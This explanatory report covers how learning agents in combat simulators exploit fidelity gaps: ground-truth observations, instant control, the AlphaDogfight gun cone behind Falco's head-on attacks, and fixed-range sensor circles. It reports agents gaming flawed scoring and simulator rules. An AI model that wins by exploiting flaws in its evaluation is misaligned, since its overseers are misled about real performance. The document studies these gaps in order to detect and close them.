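# Fidelity gaps in combat simulators and how learning agents exploit them

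## How a combat simulator works, and why an optimizer finds its errors

A combat simulator is a computer program that plays out a battle using rules for moving, sensing, shooting and communicating. Armed forces use them to train officers, compare weapons and try out plans. Tolk (2019), in *Tutorial on the Engineering Principles of Combat Modeling and Distributed Simulation*, describes a forerunner, the Kriegsspiel, which the Prussian war counsellor von Reisswitz introduced in 1811. Players moved blocks representing infantry, cavalry and artillery over a model of the terrain, following rules for movement and losses. In 1883 the American major Livermore improved the loss rules with historical data and tried to interest General Sherman in the game. Sherman, who remembered the Civil War, turned it down, objecting that men "are not wooden blocks".

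His complaint applies to every simulator since, because each one leaves something out. Often this does little harm. An instructor who knows that the program ignores fuel can tell the class. The harm is greater when the user is another program that searches for the highest score and whose only information about war comes from the simulator. Any procedure that searches for the highest score is an optimizer. A fidelity gap is a difference between the simulator and real combat that changes which plan is best. An exploit is a strategy whose advantage disappears once someone closes the gap it relies on.

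### One time step

Many simulators divide time into steps, each representing anything from a fraction of a second to several hours of battle. For example, in a ten-second step, four tanks might advance on a ridge where a missile team is hidden. A person or program gives the tanks orders at the start of the step, and the simulator then calculates what happens. The order of the calculations varies between simulators, but the calculations themselves are much the same.

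The tanks move first. The ground is divided into cells, usually triangles, rectangles or hexagons, and each cell has attributes such as height and cover. In the simple scheme that Tolk describes, a tank has a number of movement points for the step and uses some of them for each cell on its route. A swamp uses more points than a road, and the designer can raise the number of points needed for a cell that holds mines or lies under enemy fire. The tank moves until its points run out.

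Then the units look for each other. The easiest method is to give every unit the ground truth, the complete and correct state of the battle. A more careful simulator computes what each unit could detect. A unit can detect a target only if its sensor responds to some property, such as heat, that the target gives off in a different amount from the background. Detail in one part of a simulator therefore calls for detail in another. If the program stores no temperature for the hillside, it can't determine whether an infrared sight picks out the missile team.

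A unit that has found a target can fire. For a single aimed shot, the probability of kill is usually the chance of hitting multiplied by the chance that a hit destroys the target. If a missile hits six times in ten and half of its hits destroy a tank, the probability of kill is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The probability that at least one of n shots destroys the tank is then 1 − (1 − 0.3)ⁿ, or about 0.66 for three shots. This formula treats the shots as independent, so a simulated gunner who has misjudged the range once is no more likely to misjudge it again.

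Units also pass on what they have seen. In many models, two radios can communicate if they share a frequency, are within range and have a clear line between them. Some models of larger formations assume that every message arrives, perhaps after a delay. Finally, the simulator tallies attrition, the loss of people and equipment. It removes what the fire destroyed, records which damaged vehicles can no longer move, shoot or communicate, and advances the clock.

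A simulator can tally losses in two ways. A stochastic model draws random numbers, so the same actions can end differently. For example, it might pick a number between 0 and 1 and destroy the tank if the number is below 0.3. A deterministic model always gives the same result for the same starting state and actions. It might subtract 0.3 of a tank from the company's strength and continue with the fractional value.

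### How a program learns from it

A learning agent is a program that improves its decisions by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, it repeats a task many times and shifts towards the actions that earned a higher score. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the positions of its own tanks and of any enemy forces they have detected. It then chooses an action, such as an order to move or fire, and receives a numerical reward, perhaps +1 for destroying an enemy vehicle and −1 for losing one of its own. The rule that determines which action it takes for each observation is called the policy. The policy usually starts out close to random. After each batch of battles, the training procedure adjusts it so that the agent more often takes actions that were followed by more total reward than expected, and less often takes those followed by less. The procedure does not take into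 account how a reward was earned, so a reward earned through a flaw in the simulator changes the policy as much as the same reward earned through good tactics.

### Why designers leave things out

One reason is a lack of data. According to Tolk's list of its inputs, the Army mobility model computes a vehicle's speed from eight properties of the vehicle, including the driver's tolerance of shock, and twelve properties of the surroundings, including the spacing of obstacles and the density of vegetation. Someone has to measure or guess all of these for every vehicle and every patch of ground. Other quantities are even harder to obtain. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) note that there are only dozens of historical data points on searches for missing personnel,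 and that models of physics are more mature than models of adversary behavior. A simulator is therefore likely to model a missile's flight better than it models the people who decide whether to launch it.

The other reason is speed. Training can take tens of millions of steps. Fifty million steps would take a single processor about nineteen months at one second of computing per step, or about fourteen hours at one millisecond. Evaluation also takes computing time. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024), a Naval Postgraduate School dissertation on learning agents for a combat simulator called Atlatl, reports each model's score as an average over 100,000 games. Walsh and colleagues say that even when the Air Force has a suitable simulator, it can require too much computing for exhaustive sampling, and a RAND team has written a fast substitute for one such program. Designers also make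 smaller time savings by working out in advance which cells are visible from which, and they like hexagons partly because calculating the distance between two of them takes only addition and subtraction.

Learning agents need fast simulators more than other users do, so simulators built to train them tend to be simpler than those built for staff exercises. These agents also test a simulator's rules harder than other users do.

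### The optimizer's curse

The central argument needs very little mathematics. Write V(p) for what plan p would really achieve, S(p) for the score the simulator gives it, and E(p) for the error in that score:

S(p) = V(p) + E(p)

The optimizer has access to S alone. Call the plan it picks a, and the plan that would really have been best b. Since a has the highest score, V(a) + E(a) is at least as large as V(b) + E(b). Rearranged, this becomes

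V(b) − V(a) ≤ E(a) − E(b)

The left side is the real value that the user loses by trusting the simulator. This loss can be above zero only if the simulator overrates a by more than it overrates b. A high score can come from merit or from favourable error, and a search for the highest score selects for both.

Decision analysts call the resulting over-optimism the optimizer's curse, a name that Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, traces to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. It arises even if the scores are right on average. Suppose that all plans are really worth 0 and that their errors are independent draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One plan taken at random will appear to be worth 0, give or take. The best of many will not. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value,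 standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a handy formula for the expected largest of n such draws:

(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

On average, the winner among three plans looks 0.85 standard deviations better than it is. The overestimate rises to about 2.5 standard deviations for a hundred plans and about 4.9 for a million, and the winner's apparent advantage is entirely error.

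Gelman is careful to say that the curse lies in the estimate and need not spoil the choice. That is plainly so in the example, where every plan is worth the same and the optimizer loses nothing by picking any of them. Real plans differ in value, and if they differ a lot the curse fades. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the original paper, give figures for three alternatives with the errors just described. When the true values are equal, the winner disappoints by 0.85 on average. When they lie one standard deviation apart the figure is 0.54, and the highest score belongs to the best alternative 73 percent of the time. At three standard deviations the disappointment is down to 0.07 and the choice is right 98 percent of the time. (The first version of these numbers came from a faulty simulation, and it had made the curse look smaller than it is.)

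A combat simulator's errors come from its rules, so one flaw in the rules can affect many plans in the same way. If the rules leave out fuel, the simulator overrates every plan that depends on long marches. The earlier example instead treats errors as independent from plan to plan. If they were, a simulator with modest errors would be fairly safe to optimize against.

A simulator that scores every plan ten points too high still ranks them correctly, but an error that affects only some plans can change the ranking. Suppose that, out of a million plans, one in a hundred exploits an omission in the simulator. Those plans are really worth −1, but the omission adds 5 to their score, so they appear to be worth 4. The best of the remaining plans is worth 2, and the simulator scores it correctly. The optimizer therefore picks a plan worth −1 over one worth 2. It can make this mistake without examining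 all million plans, since a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one of the overrated ones.

Shared errors have three consequences that the example with independent errors does not show. First, running more battles does not remove them. In a stochastic model, part of the error is luck, and averaging over 100,000 games reduces that part to about a three-hundredth of its size in a single game. The effect of a missing rule is the same in every game, so averaging does not reduce it. Second, agreement between training runs is weak evidence against such an error, because agents trained from different random starts all face the same omission and may well settle on the same plan. Third, a learning agent can find a shared error more easily than a scattered one. With independent errors, plans similar to a lucky one are no better than any others. When similar plans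 share an error, a policy that exploits the omission a little scores a little higher, and one that exploits it more may score higher still, so training can move toward the error in small steps.

The standard remedy for the curse is to mark high scores down. The analyst states in advance how widely the true values probably vary and how large the errors probably are, then uses Bayes' rule to compute the expected true value given the score. If both spreads are equal and the average plan is worth 0, this means halving every score. In the lecture slides *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025), Ben-Haim notes that this removes the curse, then asks of the necessary probability distributions, "where do you get these pdf's?" That is hard to answer for combat because there are few real battles to compare with the simulated ones. Halving every score also leaves the ranking unchanged, so the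 optimizer still picks the same plan. To change the choice, the analyst would have to know which plans the simulator overrates, and could then use that knowledge to repair the simulator itself.

### Why games are a poor guide

Programs that learn by playing against themselves have beaten the best human players at chess and go. They avoid this kind of curse because their simulators use the actual rules of the game. A move that wins in the simulator also wins in a real game, so the error E(p) is zero for every plan.

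Walsh and colleagues tried to measure how far military work departs from this. They took ten games and test environments common in AI research, from tic-tac-toe to the strategy game StarCraft II, and ten command tasks, such as managing sensors or planning an air attack. They rated each on ten characteristics that make a problem hard, from 0 for absent to 4 for present to a large extent. The median game had 2.5 of the ten characteristics, and the median command task had 9. The sharpest contrast relevant here is in how fast the environment changes, meaning how soon past tactics go out of date. All ten games scored 0, while the command tasks scored between 1 and 4, with retargeting nuclear weapons the highest. The team attributes this to the constant rules of games, which game-playing algorithms exploit, whereas in military tasks "nature and the adversary intervene". People who manage sensors,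 for example, face daily changes in the enemy's forces and in the rules for identifying a target.

The ratings are judgments. The team scored the games itself from documents and experience, but scored the command tasks by interviewing serving officers, so a difference of one point on one characteristic means little. The gap between 2.5 and 9 is too wide to come from differences in judgment or scoring method alone, but it shows how the problems differ and is not direct evidence of how a trained agent would fail. One of the team's own trials comes closer to such evidence. It compared two programs for recognising targets from the air, one that used reinforcement learning alone and another that added recommendations from an expert system, a program built on rules supplied by people. Only the combined program still performed well when the sensors were noisy.

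A combat simulator used for training has rules as constant as those of chess, and an agent can master them in the same way. Unlike chess, however, the simulator is meant to represent war, and the agent has mastered only the program.

### Abstractions, bugs and badly written rewards

Three different faults can produce the same absurd behaviour from an agent in a simulator, and each needs its own repair. People tend to say that the agent has found a bug, even though there often isn't one.

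A deliberate abstraction is a simplification the designer chose. Leaving fuel out of a simulator of two-hour battles is a reasonable abstraction, but it becomes a fidelity gap if somebody uses the same program for a two-week campaign. A software bug is a departure from what the designer intended, such as a misplaced sign that adds a shell to the magazine each time a gun fires. Engineers catch bugs through verification, in which they ask, in Tolk's wording, "Did we build the simulation correctly?" In validation they ask "Did we build the correct simulation?", meaning whether the model represents the world well enough for its intended use. A program can pass verification and still leave out fuel. An abstraction and a bug can be impossible to tell apart from the simulator's behaviour alone. For example, tanks may cross impassable ground because the designer chose coarse cells or because a programmer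 forgot a check.

A badly written reward is an error in how the agent is scored, and it can occur even in an accurate simulator. Suppose the task is to hold a bridge, but the reward counts enemy vehicles destroyed. An agent may learn to leave the bridge and hunt vehicles across the countryside. More realistic terrain or sensors would not fix this, since the agent would do the same in a perfect copy of the world. Tolk's principle is that what a simulator represents, how its units make decisions and how people measure success should all match. In the bridge example, the simulator may represent the world correctly while the measure of success is wrong.

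The distinction matters because an abstraction has no obvious fix, unlike a bug, which has an agreed repair once someone finds it, or a bad reward, which needs to be replaced. The designer left the detail out to keep the simulator fast or because the data was lacking, so restoring it would slow the simulator or require that data.

### The test for an exploit

An experiment can settle whether a strategy is an exploit, at least for one gap at a time. Researchers close the gap, run the same plan again and check whether it still has an advantage.

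Suppose a trained agent wins 80 of 100 battles in a simulator with unlimited ammunition, and a sensible scripted plan wins 50. The experimenter gives each gun a realistic stock of shells, changes nothing else and runs both again. If the agent now wins 45 and the scripted plan 48, the agent's advantage came from the unlimited ammunition and its strategy was an exploit. If the agent wins 75 and the scripted plan 48, the strategy has some other merit or relies on some other gap. The experimenter must rerun the scripted plan because a repair can make the battle harder for both. If the agent dropped from 80 wins to 60 while the scripted plan dropped from 50 to 30, the agent's drop would be little evidence of an exploit. The experimenter must also keep the agent's policy frozen, because an agent that trains again in the repaired simulator may find a different way to win, and its new score would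 not measure the old strategy.

Few published studies of combat agents go this far, so this report separates two grades of evidence. An observed exploit is one that a trained agent or a search program was seen to use. A derived exploit follows from a model's equations but has no known published case. For example, the standard formula for artillery calculates the chance that a shell destroys a given target by dividing the area the shell makes lethal by the whole area under fire. If the designer enters a single lethal area for all troops, soldiers in trenches die at the same rate as soldiers in the open. Digging then takes time and saves nobody, so the highest-scoring plan never digs. The algebra is certain, but it is only a prediction that a learning agent would adopt this plan. The prediction could fail because training may never reach the plan or because some other rule of the simulator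 may happen to reward staying put.

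## Perfect information and instant control

When a simulator gives a learning agent the ground truth, the policy receives the position, speed, heading and remaining health of every enemy unit from the simulator's own record of the battle, immediately and without error. A commander would have to search for this information and might get it late, get it wrong or be deceived by the enemy.

Write s(t) for the true state of the enemy at time t and o(t) for what the agent observes. Copying the record means

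o(t) = s(t)

A simulator with sensors computes something closer to

o(t) = s(t − k) + e

for the enemy units that a sensor has found, and nothing for the others. Here k is the delay in reporting and e is the measurement error. If a column drives at 10 metres per second and the report takes two minutes to arrive, the column is 1,200 metres from where the report puts it. A decoy distorts the picture in another way, by adding a unit to o(t) that does not exist in s(t).

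In a simple simulator, units also carry out orders exactly, and in the same time step the agent issues them. In a real company, someone has to write and send the order, someone else has to understand it, and the drivers have to start their engines. The situation may have changed by then, so a commander gives orders for the battle expected in ten minutes, whereas an agent with instant control can respond to the current situation.

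### What these gaps reward

Suppose an enemy force is equally likely to come through either of two valleys. A defender who masses in one valley wins 80 percent of the time if it is the right one and 20 percent if it is not. A defender who holds the force in reserve between the valleys reaches either one late and wins 60 percent of the time. Sending scouts reveals the right valley but weakens the main force, so the defender wins there 70 percent of the time instead of 80.

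A commander who does not know which valley the enemy is in should send scouts, which wins 70 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for holding a reserve and 50 percent for guessing. An agent that reads the enemy's position from the simulator wins 80 percent of the time by massing its forces at once. Scouts and reserves only lower that agent's score, so training removes them from its policy. This prediction is weaker if the enemy can switch valleys late, because the agent knows the enemy's current position but not its next move, so a reserve still has some value.

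Hiding loses its value in the same way if the opponent also reads the true record, because camouflage, smoke and dummy tanks then take time without changing what the opponent observes. An agent trained against such an opponent has no reason to learn to use them.

Instant control lets an agent time its attacks to the second. Four tanks can come over four different ridges at once, fire at the same target and withdraw before it can fire back. If each order took effect after a random delay of up to a minute, the tanks would arrive separately and the enemy could fight them one at a time. All of these are derived exploits. The best-documented case of an agent observed using perfect information and precise control to win comes from air combat.

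### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials contest between September 2019 and August 2020. Eight teams trained agents to fly one simulated F-16 fighter against another at close range, with guns only. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the arena, and *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) gives the organisers' account. The simulation used JSBSim, an open-source flight model with a good reputation for accuracy, so the flight physics was among its better parts.

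The agents' observations were much less realistic. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), who developed Lockheed Martin's second-place entry, describe the interface in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. Each agent received the opponent's position, velocity, attitude (the direction the aircraft points and how it is banked), rates of turn and health, all without sensor noise. It could move the stick, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second.

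The gun was a cone projecting from the aircraft's nose. An opponent took damage whenever it was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and within one degree of the nose. At a distance of d feet, the rate was

damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500

The damage rate inside the gun cone fell from 1 at 500 feet to 0.4 at 2,000 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. The simulation had no shells or trigger. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* explains that with the cone, teams did not have to train an agent when to fire, a skill for which data is scarce.

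The damage formula depends on distance and on where the attacker's nose points, but not on where the target's nose points, so a shot from the front does as much damage as one from behind. Fighter pilots learn to get behind an opponent, into a position from which the opponent can't dislodge them. Pope and colleagues trained one policy to do that and two "shooter" policies whose rewards ignored the angle to the opponent's tail. Both shooters learned to attack from every side, including head-on, but the policy trained to get behind the opponent did better from neutral starting positions. The final agent switched among all three policies, up to ten times a second.

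The winner relied far more heavily on the frontal attack. Heron Systems, a small company, trained its agent, Falco, through billions of dogfights against a league of 102 other agents. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Falco would turn towards its enemy at once, fly straight at it while firing, and veer away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Against other programs, Falco scored 213 kills and died 16 times. It beat Lockheed Martin's agent 16 to 4 in the final, and DeMay and colleagues attribute the win to its "aggressive and highly accurate forward gun attacks".

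Falco then fought Banger, the call sign of an F-16 pilot with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft who had graduated from the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and flew with replica controls. Falco won all five fights, mostly with quick kills at the merge, when the two aircraft first meet, and Banger never fired a shot. In the fifth fight, Banger changed tactics and took the combat down towards 1,000 feet, because descending below that altitude counted as a loss. This was sensible, since Heron's agents had broken that floor in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier rounds. But Heron had since trained them to avoid this, and Banger survived longer but lost.

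### What the training rules forbid

American pilots who practise dogfighting may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take a gun shot at an angle of more than 135 degrees, where 180 degrees is head-on. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the trials for DARPA, told Aviation Week that both aircraft "were violating routinely" these limits. The Center for Public Integrity adds that pilots may not directly face off, but this seems too broad, since later live tests included nose-to-nose runs with no reported breach of the rules.

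These are peacetime safety rules and would not apply in war, so breaking them does not make the tactic an exploit. But they did affect the match. Banger said the rules build habits, that he might be uncomfortable pulling his aircraft into a possible collision, and that the agent would take advantage of this. He also said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot for him in real combat.

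The danger behind the 500-foot rule is a better reason for doubt. A pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage and lose an engine. Pope and colleagues list two ways to lose health in the simulator, the opponent's cone and the altitude floor, but not collisions or debris. The cone also encourages the attacker to stay on course, because damage rises until the aircraft are 500 feet apart. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, they cover that distance in 0.28 seconds. An agent that stays on course to inflict the most damage has only that long to get out of the way, so passes at 100 feet are unsurprising. If collisions and debris destroyed both aircraft in the simulator, the same policy would risk losing its aircraft on every near miss.

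That might still be a good trade for a cheap drone, but it would be a poor one for a crewed fighter, as would Falco's record of roughly one loss for every thirteen kills.

### Where the margin came from

Commentators have explained the 5–0 result in different ways. In *Welcome to the future of air combat*, an article in the Royal Aeronautical Society's magazine, Hunt stresses that the agent always knew its opponent's precise location, which no agent in a real aircraft could. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) treats the result as showing precise manoeuvring that may surpass human ability. The simplified gun is a third possible explanation.

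The organisers tried to give Banger the same information as the agent. Current and former pilots helped them design the headset's display, which marked the enemy aircraft and showed its distance, relative altitude, closing speed and health. Banger therefore had far more than the view from a cockpit, but he still had to read the numbers and turn them into movements of the stick.

The timing of the kills also suggests that information was not the main factor. A pilot is most likely to lose track of an opponent in the middle of a turning fight, when the opponent passes behind or above him. Most of Banger's defeats came at the merge, when the enemy was close and in front of him, and perfect information adds least to what a pilot can see for himself.

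The final between the two programs helps to isolate the effect of control, because Falco and the Lockheed Martin agent had the same information and the same gun. The score of 16 to 4 must therefore have come from how they flew. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, told Aviation Week that Falco issued commands about ten times a second while its rivals seemed to issue 50, so faster commands don't explain the win. He attributed it to smoothness. When the two aircraft flew at each other, both did damage, but the nose of Lockheed Martin's aircraft slipped out of line for fractions of a second while Falco's stayed on target.

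But that precision depends on accurate information. At a distance of 1,000 feet, one degree is about 17 feet to the side. If the agent's estimate of the enemy's position were 50 feet off to one side, it would aim almost three degrees wide and do no damage, no matter how smoothly it flew. The effects of information and control therefore can't just be added together, because fine control is worth much less to an agent that doesn't know exactly where to point.

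Lockheed Martin's team found a small example of this sensitivity when identical networks running on different graphics processors gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million. The differences compounded as the simulator fed in a new command 50 times a second, turning some would-be wins into losses and some would-be losses into wins. The team responded by truncating the policy's inputs and outputs. Because the changes went in both directions, they don't show that noise would have made the agent worse, only that some results depended on differences far smaller than the error of any sensor.

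The gun probably mattered too. A real shell takes about a second to cover 3,000 feet, so a pilot has to aim ahead of a crossing target. A real gun that is on target for a tenth of a second also fires only a few rounds. In the simulator, shells had no flight time, and the gun did damage whenever it was aligned with the target, without using ammunition. The missing flight time matters most for shots from the side and least for head-on shots. The damage from momentary alignment helped Falco in both kinds of shot.

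Some of the artificial conditions favoured the human. Banger sat in a chair, free of the high accelerations of a real dogfight. He had watched the earlier rounds and could adapt from one fight to the next, while Falco's policy was frozen. Five fights against one pilot are also a small sample. An agent that won only 55 percent of its fights would sweep a series of five about one time in twenty. Luck looks less likely as an explanation because Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a Weapons Instructor Course graduate 5–0, partly with shots from head-on and from the side. Still, both agents had trained in the same simulator, so their agreement is weak evidence that the tactic would work outside it.

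The trials used one set of rules, so they can't show how much each of the three causes contributed to the 5–0 margin. An experimenter could measure this by rerunning the frozen agent against a human or scripted opponent with noise in the enemy's position, then with delayed controls, then with a gun that fires shells. Trained agents certainly used the forward gun attack, and it probably depends on the simulator, but nobody has measured that dependence. DeMay and colleagues list "perfect state information" among the unrealistic features of the agents' wins over human pilots.

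### Limits on AlphaStar

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained AlphaStar, its agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, with limits on what it could see and how fast it could act. The game already hides enemy units that no friendly unit can see, so AlphaStar always had a reason to scout. An early version still had an advantage over people because it could read the details of every visible unit on the map at once, whereas a human player sees those details only for the part of the map on the screen.

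That version beat two professional players 10–0 in matches that DeepMind showed in January 2019. DeepMind also trained a version that had to move a camera around the map, and one of the same professionals beat it in a live game. The loss is weak evidence that the wider view decided the earlier matches, since it was a single game and the camera version had trained for only a week.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues restricted the agent to a camera view and to 22 actions in any five seconds. It still ranked above 99.8 percent of ranked human players, so most of its strength evidently did not depend on seeing the whole map or acting at an unlimited rate. The result does not show whether the earlier agent's tactics depended on those advantages, because the later agent was trained afresh and could find new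 ones. The cap also closes only part of the control gap, because it limits how often the agent acts but not how accurately, and an agent can still save its actions for a burst at the moment that decides a fight.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

The dogfighting agents have since flown a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that software can fly it while safety pilots sit on board. In December 2022, four teams from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, the successor to the trials, flew their agents on it against simulated enemies with simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

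In September 2023 the aircraft fought a crewed F-16. According to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* (2024), the testers began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose runs, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The programme made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and its engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of code in that time. An official said the agents had broken none of the training rules.

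Learning agents can therefore control a real fighter and keep to the rules that Falco ignored, though the programme manager told reporters that gaps between simulation and reality remained. It is not publicly known whether the agents still win under those rules, because officials withheld the win-loss ratio on national security grounds, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). The flights also provide little evidence about Falco's tactic, because the aircraft stayed outside the range at which the simulated cone did most of its damage.

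The agent that flew the X-62A still had perfect information in real flight. Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, points out that its data about the adversary, a crewed F-16, came from the F-16 itself rather than from sensors. Search, an Air Force test pilot, lists what an agent would face if it had to rely on sensors: warning receivers that report threats that aren't there, infrared cameras that lose a target when it contrasts too little with the sky, and navigation that drifts by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more without GPS.

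Partial information also changes what a policy has to learn. In Search's own training program, an agent steers a simulated F-16 down a tunnel. In the last version he describes, the agent received only nine distance readings from each of the four most recent time steps. A single set of readings gives the position of the walls but not the aircraft's speed or drift, so the agent has to work these out by comparing readings over time. An agent that receives the true state never has to learn this. The tunnel contains no enemy, so the agent does not face the harder problem of an opponent who hides or misleads.

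In an April 2026 test, the X-62A used a real sensor, an infrared search-and-track pod that finds aircraft by their heat. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts of a T-38 training jet in eight flights. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) presents the test as a move from simulated target data to live readings from the aircraft's own sensor. The test is the clearest sign so far that an agent can do useful work without perfect data. But an intercept means flying into a good position against another aircraft, which is easier than a dogfight and needs less precision than holding a one-degree cone on a turning enemy. To measure how much the agent lost by giving up perfect data, the testers would have to fly the same agent with both kinds of data. The next upgrade will add a radar,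 according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026).

DARPA is now turning to combat beyond visual range, where an agent learns about the enemy only through sensors and messages, which the enemy has good reason to jam or falsify. In July 2026, it announced that an agent had flown an F-16 from a new test fleet intended for this work (DARPA, 2026). Brigadier General James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how such agents would perform in the fog and friction of war.

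## Sensors and weapons modelled as circles of fixed range

In combat beyond visual range, much depends on which side detects the other first and whose missiles reach further. The simplest way to model detection and missile reach is to draw a circle of fixed radius around each unit. A radar with a range of 100 km then detects every aircraft inside 100 km and none outside, whatever the aircraft's size, height or heading. A missile battery with a range of 60 km can hit anything inside 60 km. The program only has to compare a distance with a fixed number, which takes almost no computing time.

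Analysts call a sensor of this kind a cookie-cutter sensor because its coverage has a sharp edge. A designer can choose the radius so that the sensor finds the right number of targets on average, but the error for any single route can still be large. The model understates the risk outside the circle, and the error there is usually largest just beyond the edge, where an agent has the most reason to fly.

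### Sweep width

The mathematics comes from search theory, which Koopman and others developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* gives the standard definitions. Suppose an aircraft flies past a sensor in a straight line. Its lateral range, x, is its distance from the sensor at the closest point. The lateral range curve, p(x), is the chance that the sensor detects the aircraft at some time during the whole pass. For a cookie-cutter sensor of range R,

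p(x) = 1 if x is between −R and R, and 0 otherwise

where negative values of x mean a pass on the other side. The sweep width, W, is the area under the curve:

W = ∫ p(x) dx

A sensor's sweep width, W, measures how much it finds when targets are spread evenly. A patrol aircraft flying at speed v over a sea with N ships per square kilometre detects N × v × W ships an hour on average. With one ship per 10,000 square kilometres, a speed of 500 km/h and a sweep width of 200 km, it detects an average of ten ships an hour.

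The area under the cookie-cutter curve is a rectangle of height 1 and width 2R, so a range of 100 km gives a sweep width of 200 km. A designer who knows a real sensor's sweep width can halve it to get the radius. The real sensor then detects as many targets outside this circle as it misses inside it. Richardson's *Empirical Sweep Width Analysis (Air to Surface)* defines sweep width by this balance and estimates it from 3,861 reports of aircraft sighting vessels at sea. Richardson had to sort the reports by vessel size, altitude, visibility, wind, swell and cloud cover because each affects how far away people see a boat, whereas a single radius averages over all of these factors.

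Very different sensors can share a sweep width. One might detect half of all targets out to 200 km. Another might follow a bell-shaped curve, with certain detection at distance zero and a gradual decline:

p(x) = exp(−πx² / W²)

Koopman's own model describes a lookout in a patrol aircraft searching for a ship's wake. The chance of a sighting at any instant falls with the cube of the distance, which leads to

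p(x) = 1 − exp(−W² / (4πx²))

With a sweep width of 200 km, the four curves give these chances of detection:

| Lateral range curve | Pass at 50 km | Pass at 101 km | Pass at 150 km | Four sensors, each passed at 101 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie-cutter | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Half of all targets out to 200 km | 50% | 50% | 50% | 94% |
| Bell-shaped | 82% | 45% | 17% | 91% |
| Inverse cube | 72% | 27% | 13% | 71% |

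The patrol aircraft would find ten ships an hour with any of these sensors if the ships were spread evenly across all lateral ranges. But the U.S. Coast Guard warns that treating sensors with equal sweep widths as equivalent "can be very misleading" in realistic situations. The cookie-cutter model's errors cancel over all possible routes, as the errors in the optimizer's curse do over all plans. An optimizer does not spread its routes evenly, however, and its search selects a route where the error improves the score.

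### A free route past four radars

Suppose an aircraft has to pass four radars, and the simulator gives each a range of 100 km. An agent finds a route that passes each of them at 101 km. In the simulator this route carries no risk at all. If the real radars follow the bell-shaped curve, each has a 45 percent chance of detecting the aircraft, and the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.45)⁴ ≈ 0.91

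To cut the total risk to 10 percent, the aircraft would have to stay about 216 km from each radar, more than twice the distance needed in the simulator.

The 91 percent figure assumes that the four detections are independent. *Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling* (Forrest, 1987) gives formulas for other cases. If the same random factors decide every detection, such as atmospheric conditions that help all four radars or none, the combined chance is only that of the best single sensor, here 45 percent. For cases in between, Forrest takes a weighted average of the two results, with weights that depend on how strongly the detections are correlated. Equal weights give 68 percent. The route is dangerous under all of these assumptions.

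The circle's edge is arbitrary, so a small change in layout can reverse the result. If two radars are 200 km apart, an aircraft flying midway between them touches both circles, and the simulator always detects it. If they are 202 km apart, the same flight goes undetected. Under the bell-shaped curve, the extra 2 km lowers the chance of detection only from 70.4 to 69.6 percent. A defending agent that places radars can exploit this by setting the circles edge to edge, in a line that the simulator treats as impossible to cross undetected. Under the bell-shaped curve, about three in ten aircraft flying midway between neighbouring radars would get through.

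This sharp edge comes from a threshold that the modeller adds, not from the physics of radar. The strength of a radar return falls with the fourth power of distance, according to *Search/Track Radar*, a help page for AGI's modelling software, so a return from 101 km is only 4 percent weaker than one from 100 km. Forrest describes the usual method, which compares the signal with the level at which a sensor detects its target half the time. Many models nevertheless count detection as certain above that level and impossible below it.

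He also gives the best defence of the shortcut, which is that the two readings may be equivalent in practice where the chance of detection rises very steeply around the threshold. The Coast Guard manual makes a similar exception for some electronic sensors under certain conditions. For such a sensor, an agent would need a margin of only a few kilometres. But a margin of one kilometre could still be too small, and the agent has no reason to leave even that much, because the simulator treats a position one metre outside the circle as perfectly safe.

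An aircraft can also cross a sensor's circle undetected if the program checks distances only at the end of each time step. At 300 metres per second, an aircraft covers 18 km in a one-minute step, so it can pass through the 10 km-wide circle of a sensor with a 5 km range between two checks. Checking the closest point to the sensor on each leg of the route fixes this and takes only a few extra lines of arithmetic.

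### Fixed weapon ranges

A fixed circle also misrepresents a missile's reach, which depends on what the target does after launch. Suppose a missile flies for 60 seconds at an average of 1,000 metres per second, covering 60 km. An aircraft flying at 300 metres per second covers 18 km in that time. The missile can therefore reach the aircraft from up to 78 km away if it flies straight towards the launcher after launch, but from only 42 km if it flies directly away.

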